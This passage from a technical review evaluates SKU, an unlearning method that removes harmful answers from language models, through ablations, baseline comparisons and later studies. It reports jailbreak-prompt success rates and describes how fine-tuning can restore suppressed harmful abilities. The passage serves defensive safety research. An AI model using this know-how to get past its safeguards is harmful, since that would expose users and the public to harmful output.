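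The results look less good early in training. By the first measurement, perplexity had already risen from 19.84 to 23.92, about four-fifths of its total increase, while the harmful rate had fallen by only 13 of the eventual 54 points. The curves end at 1,000 steps, when SKU is still working well, so they do not show how much further a developer could train before normal answers deteriorate.

### What each loss contributes

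To find out which parts of SKU matter, Liu and colleagues removed the random disassociation loss, the preservation term, or both. With neither, SKU is the same as plain task-vector negation. The harmful rates are for prompts from the forget set:

| Version | OPT-2.7B, harmful rate | Llama 2 7B, harmful rate | Llama 2 13B, harmful rate | OPT-2.7B, normal perplexity | Llama 2 7B, normal perplexity | Llama 2 13B, normal perplexity |
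|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SKU | 3% | 3% | 3% | 25.46 | 24.86 | 24.27 |
| No random disassociation | 25.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% | 25.21 | 22.94 | 21.81 |
| No preservation term | 3% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 26.47 | 30.45 | 26.37 |
| Neither | 29.5% | 35% | 37% | 37.64 | 72.22 | 26.41 |

Adding only random disassociation to plain negation lowers the harmful rate by 26.5 to 29.5 percentage points, whereas adding only the preservation term lowers it by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Perplexity is slightly higher, and therefore slightly worse, in the full version than in the version without random disassociation.

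Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to the variety of the mismatched answers, but the ablation does not establish this. The random loss also increases the amount of harmful text in each training step, perhaps severalfold if they drew several responses per prompt, as ByteDance's script does. The copy may have moved further from the original model because it had more harmful text to learn from. A control could test this by adding the same amount of harmful text with each answer matched to its own question. If that version worked as well, the mismatching would not explain the effect.

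The preservation term mainly helps with fluency. Adding it to the other two losses lowers perplexity on all three models, most clearly on Llama 2 7B, from 30.45 to 24.86, and slightly improves BLEURT. On the 13-billion-parameter model it also seems to help with unlearning, as the harmful rate falls from 8.5% to 3% on forget-set prompts and from 11.5% to 4% on unseen ones. With so few answers, it is hard to know whether those drops would recur.

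The perplexity of 72.22 on normal prompts for plain negation on Llama 2 7B is somewhat suspect. The same model's answers to harmful prompts had a perplexity of about 24, and plain negation reached only 26.41 on the larger Llama. Liu and colleagues report only averages, and a few garbled answers could raise an average that much. Adding the random loss alone lowers the perplexity to 30.45, even though that loss does not use normal prompts.

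### Whether the comparison was fair

For each model, Liu and colleagues list a single set of training settings for SKU and the baselines, with 1,000 steps. This puts gradient ascent at a disadvantage, because it gets worse the longer it runs. Its harmful rate was already 5% after 200 steps, so stopping there or earlier might have produced a stronger baseline than the ruined model in the main table.

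Liu and colleagues' results for GA+Mismatch also differ from those of Yao and colleagues, who invented it. When Yao and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B, its answers to normal prompts got a score of −3.438 from their rating model, close to the original model's −3.338. When Liu and colleagues tested it, it produced nonsense. The two teams used different measures and may have used different settings, so Liu and colleagues' result shows that GA+Mismatch can fail badly, but it may not be the best the method can do.

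The comparison with plain negation does not control for the length of the subtracted vector. SKU's extra losses could make the vector longer as well as change its direction, and a longer vector would remove more harmful answers whatever its other effects. Liu and colleagues do not report the vectors' lengths or try other scaling factors for the baseline. On Llama 2 13B, plain negation left 37% of answers harmful with a normal perplexity of only 26.41, so there may have been room to subtract more.

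A fairer test would adjust the factor separately for SKU and plain negation until both reached the same harmful rate, then compare their answers to normal prompts. SKU might well still do better, because plain negation did worse on normal prompts for all three models while removing far less harm. But the published figures don't show how much of SKU's advantage comes from a better direction and how much from a longer vector.

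### The authors' own account of the limits

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SKU is not the best method on any single metric. Gradient ascent has a lower harmful rate, and fine-tuning gives better normal answers. Their aim is to balance the two, and they describe the ideal as a harmful rate of 0% with the utility of a fine-tuned model. This aim is reasonable, since a developer who needs both safety and working answers has little use for a method that does well on only one.

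They tested only direct harmful questions and state that SKU's resistance to jailbreak prompts is unknown. A low harmful rate in this experiment therefore does not mean the model would withstand someone trying to get around its safeguards.

They also leave open whether SKU could handle other deletion requests, such as those under the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask for the removal of their personal data. That would need a different kind of test, because a judge can tell whether an answer is harmful by reading it, but a harmless answer is no evidence that a particular person's data have stopped influencing the model.

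## What later tests found: reworded requests, general abilities, repeated use and further training

Since the original experiments, other researchers and some of SKU's inventors have used SKU as a baseline for newer methods, on other models and harder tests. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so these results may understate what SKU can do.

### Reworded requests

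A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request reworded or wrapped so that a model's safeguards fail to detect it. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested SKU against twenty such wordings. They used two sizes of Llama 3.2 and two of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. All four models were instruction-tuned and already refused most direct harmful requests. They wanted a specialist model for medicine or mathematics, so each method had to remove harmful answers while keeping the model's ability in one field. They trained on 40,000 examples from the field and 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas SKU's original experiments used at most 2,000 harmful pairs.

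The test combined each of the twenty wordings with each of 217 harmful questions, for a total of 4,340 prompts, and a judge model labelled the answers. The table gives the rates of harmful answers. "Direct unlearning" is gradient ascent on the harmful examples together with ordinary training on the field.

| Model | Original | Medicine: direct unlearning | Medicine: SKU | Mathematics: direct unlearning | Mathematics: SKU |
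|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.1% | 22.9% | 10.9% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.2% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 11.1% | 22.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.6% | 41.9% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 6.5% |

In medicine, SKU had a much lower harmful rate than direct unlearning on every model. In mathematics, direct unlearning did better on the two smallest models, where it stopped nearly every jailbreak prompt. But it did slightly worse than SKU on Llama 3.2 3B, and it left OLMo 2 7B more vulnerable than before. SKU and direct unlearning ranked in the same order in all eight comparisons when tested on a further 2,000 prompts, built from 100 questions from another source.

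SKU's main advantage here is consistency. Its highest rate for any combination of model, field and prompt set was 12%. Sasaki and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, a common form of safety training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Its rates ranged from 2.5% to 29%. Eraser, which applies gradient ascent to harmful prompts padded with random text, had rates from 0% to 46%.

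A success rate of 6.5% is still a serious weakness if an attacker can keep trying, because it averages 1.3 successes per question over twenty wordings. Sasaki and colleagues do not report how the successes are distributed across questions. An attacker who tries all twenty wordings will usually get an answer if nearly every question has one that works, but if the successes cluster on a few questions, most of the others are safe from these wordings. The wordings came from earlier research, so they were not designed to get around SKU in particular.

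For this test, Sasaki and colleagues modified SKU by replacing the preservation term with ordinary training on the medical or mathematical examples. This training takes place in stage one, so the subtraction reverses it along with the harmful training.

When Sasaki and colleagues trained the models only on medicine or mathematics, the harmful rate on the 4,340 prompts rose for every model in both fields. Medical training raised it from 10% to 59% for Llama 3.2 3B. Reversing a weight change that weakens a model's safeguards may strengthen them, so some of SKU's resistance to jailbreak prompts could come from subtracting the medical or mathematical training. Subtracting a vector trained only on the field, with no harmful examples, would show how much of the resistance comes from this.

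Their own method, Exclusive Unlearning, kept the harmful rate on jailbreak prompts at 0.3% or below. It trains the model to forget everything except a chosen field, and a filter replaces the resulting nonsense with a fixed refusal. With medicine as the chosen field, OLMo 2 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71% to 0.4%. This loss may be acceptable in a medical assistant, but it makes the method unsuitable for the general-purpose models that SKU is meant for.

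### General abilities

The change to the preservation term also affects what the study can show about SKU's side effects. Subtracting the medical training should make medical answers worse, while direct unlearning keeps the benefit of that training.

On summarising patients' questions, SKU scored lowest of the trained models in all four comparisons, roughly half as high as direct unlearning. On medical multiple-choice questions, its average ranged from 3.6 percentage points below the original model's to 3.3 points above it.

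The mathematics results are harder to explain. MATH is a set of competition problems:

| Model | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: direct unlearning | GSM8K: SKU | MATH: original | MATH: direct unlearning | MATH: SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 42.1% | 30.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.5% | 62.5% | 34.7% | 23.0% | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.7% | 51.1% | 52.3% | 8.7% | 11.5% | 5.9% |
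| OLMo 2 7B | 71.3% | 69.1% | 72.0% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 5.4% |

On GSM8K, SKU scored far below direct unlearning with Llama 3.2 3B, but still above the original model. It slightly outperformed direct unlearning with both OLMo models. On MATH, SKU scored below the original on all four models. One would expect subtracting mathematical training to lower scores, and the equations do not explain the gains on GSM8K. Because GSM8K's scoring requires an exact match, the gains may have more to do with how the models write their answers than with how well they reason. Sasaki and colleagues do not discuss this.

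Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) tested SKU's side effects more broadly in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*. Its first author, Zheyuan Liu, was also first author of the original SKU paper. The task was to stop models from answering questions on the basis of social stereotypes. They used the BBQ benchmark, in which each question follows a short scene. Some scenes do not contain the answer, so the right response is that there is not enough information. Others include a detail that settles the question.

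Fairness in the next table is accuracy on BBQ. Reasoning is average accuracy on six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, logic, physical common sense and general knowledge:

| Method | Mistral 7B: fairness | Mistral 7B: reasoning | Mixtral 8x7B: fairness | Mixtral 8x7B: reasoning | Llama 3 8B: fairness | Llama 3 8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.3% | 52.6% | 45.3% | 62.2% | 45.2% | 59.8% |
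| Fine-tuning on fair answers | 83.4% | 50.5% | 90.1% | 59.1% | 86.8% | 57.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.2% | 35.1% | 91.3% | 45.1% | 89.8% | 45.9% |
| Task vector | 54.4% | 47.6% | 69.5% | 56.2% | 70.4% | 52.6% |
| GA+Mismatch | 79.2% | 48.7% | 82.9% | 56.4% | 75.4% | 53.6% |
| SKU | 77.0% | 48.8% | 78.0% | 56.6% | 77.6% | 54.8% |
| SDU | 90.9% | 50.9% | 94.5% | 59.8% | 89.9% | 59.0% |

SKU lowered the models' average reasoning accuracy by 3.9 to 5.5 points. Accuracy fell further, by 5 to 8 points, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Fluency tests like those in the original experiments could easily miss such losses.

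SKU was between 7 and 23 points fairer than plain task-vector negation on the three models and slightly better at reasoning, which supports its design. But GA+Mismatch, which had produced gibberish in the original experiments, did about as well as SKU. This adds to the suspicion that better settings would have improved its results in those experiments.

Fine-tuning on fair answers beat SKU on both measures for all three models. This may not hold for harmful requests, because every BBQ question has a known right answer that a model can learn, and in the original experiments fine-tuning on safe answers did little for Llama 2 7B. Still, a developer who has good answers to train on should try fine-tuning before SKU.

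Liu and colleagues also calculated a bias score, which is 100% if every answer follows the stereotype, −100% if every answer goes against it, and 0% if the answers lean neither way. SKU moved Mistral 7B from 5.6% to −6.4% and Mixtral 8x7B from 4.3% to −6.3%, so both models ended up slightly further from neutral, on the opposite side. One would expect this from subtracting too much, and a scaling factor below 1 might have brought the score closer to zero. It would not necessarily have improved accuracy, and the paper doesn't report SKU's settings.

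SDU, the paper's own method, had the best result on nearly every average. Like SKU, it first trains a copy of the model on the unwanted answers, but it uses the copy only to find the weights that matter most for those answers. It then adjusts these weights in the original model, using fair answers as a guide.

### Repeated use

If a developer discovers a new kind of harmful answer after applying SKU, the obvious response is to apply SKU again to the unlearned model. Each round subtracts another vector from the previous round's weights.

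Guangyao Dou, Zheyuan Liu and colleagues studied repeated unlearning in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024). They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten old books, which stood in for copyrighted ones, and then removed one book at a time. Dou and Liu had also worked on SKU, but this study tested only plain task-vector negation and not SKU.

With plain negation, Llama 3.1 still scored 66% on MMLU after the first book, but 49% after the fifth, 31% after the sixth and zero after the ninth. Mistral 7B still scored 56% after the fourth book but zero after the fifth. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the models could no longer produce a valid answer.

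On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates a chatbot's responses out of ten, Llama 3.1 still scored 7.9 after the eighth book, close to its initial 8.2, even though its MMLU score had fallen by almost half. A developer who checks only whether the model still chats well could miss serious damage.

Dou and colleagues' remedy, Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), keeps SKU's pairing of prompts with mismatched responses from the forget set. It replaces the preservation term with a mask that lets training change only the weights whose gradients are at least one standard deviation above the mean. After unlearning all ten books, Llama 3.1 scored 60% on MMLU and 8.0 on MT-Bench. General ability declined faster when the researchers removed the mask, and the model forgot less when they removed the mismatched pairs, which agrees with the original ablation of SKU.

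SSU's results on forgetting are weaker than its results on stability. Dou and colleagues measured how many words the model's continuation of a passage shared with the real text. For the first book, the overlap score was 0.272 before unlearning and 0.252 after. For books the model had not been trained on, it was already 0.235. The models had little of the books' wording to forget, so the experiment is better evidence about how much unlearning damages the model than about how well it removes text.

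Wuerkaixi and colleagues did test SKU itself under repeated use. They took Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, trained it on TOFU's fictional authors and removed the authors in five groups of four. Their utility score combines several measures of how well the model handles everything else:

| Groups removed | Task vector | SKU | ALKN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.493 | 0.513 |
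| 2 | 0.458 | 0.410 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.387 | 0.333 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.302 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.222 | 0.453 |

SKU preserved more utility than the plain task vector did after one removal, but less after every later one. By the end it had lost 58% of the original utility. This may be partly because of how Wuerkaixi and colleagues implemented the preservation term, which they describe as eliminating knowledge of the normal data from the copy. They do not give the loss they used. If they pushed the copy away from the original model on normal prompts, then, according to the calculation for small weight changes, each subtraction would also have moved the unlearned model further from the original.

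They attribute the general decline to two causes. In accumulative decline, each removal does some damage, and the damage adds up. In cascading degradation, removing one group also makes the model partly forget similar groups that are due to be removed later. When stage one reaches those groups, it has to teach the copy more. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so if earlier removals have cut p from 0.9 to 0.5, the gradient starts out five times as large. The resulting vector can be longer, and subtracting it can do more harm.

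Wuerkaixi and colleagues checked this with negative preference optimization. The model's probabilities for a later group's answers had already dropped before it unlearned that group. For a similar amount of forgetting, removing a group after others also reduced utility more than removing it from the original model.

Their remedy is Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation (ALKN), which changes the training of the copy in three ways:

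- **Soft labels** reduce the influence of text the model has already partly forgotten. Each token's loss has a weight of σ(10(p − 1)), where p is the probability before training and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.5 for a token with probability 1, but only 0.007 for a token with probability 0.5.
- **A changing mask** lets training adjust all the weights at first but only 30% of them by the end. It favours weights that earlier removals did not use.
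- **A lower learning rate** applies to weights that earlier removals changed a lot.

After five removals, ALKN retained 87% of the original utility, and its answers about the last group overlapped with the correct ones about as much as SKU's did. Without the soft labels, utility fell to 0.335, though that version also forgot more.

ALKN did less well when the removals were closely related. After Llama 2 7B unlearned three Harry Potter books in turn, its score fell 34% on related material and 27% on general text. *FIT* (2026) argues that ALKN remains vulnerable to severe forgetting after many requests. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested ALKN only on text that the models had largely memorised. A model may give many words of a harmful answer a probability well below 1 from the start, in which case soft labels calculated with the same formula would almost stop the training.

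More simply, a developer who has kept the original model can add the new examples to the old forget set, train a new harmful model from the original weights and subtract once. This repeats stage one but avoids stacking one subtraction on another. Nobody has published a test of SKU used this way.

### Further training

Fine-tuning a model after unlearning often brings back what the unlearning suppressed, even when the new training data are harmless. Sasaki and colleagues found this with their method, Exclusive Unlearning. After they fine-tuned an unlearned model on just 400 ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful responses rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only for models that won't be trained further.

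Repeated unlearning can also bring back removed content, because each new removal fine-tunes the model on other material. Dou and colleagues found that books they had already removed could partly re-emerge when they removed later ones. This happened with every unlearning method they tested, including SSU.

None of these studies fine-tuned a model after applying SKU, so they don't show how long its effect would last during further training. SKU's training includes nothing designed to resist later changes to the weights. A developer who plans to fine-tune an unlearned model should therefore measure its harmful rate again afterwards, with jailbreak prompts as well as direct questions.
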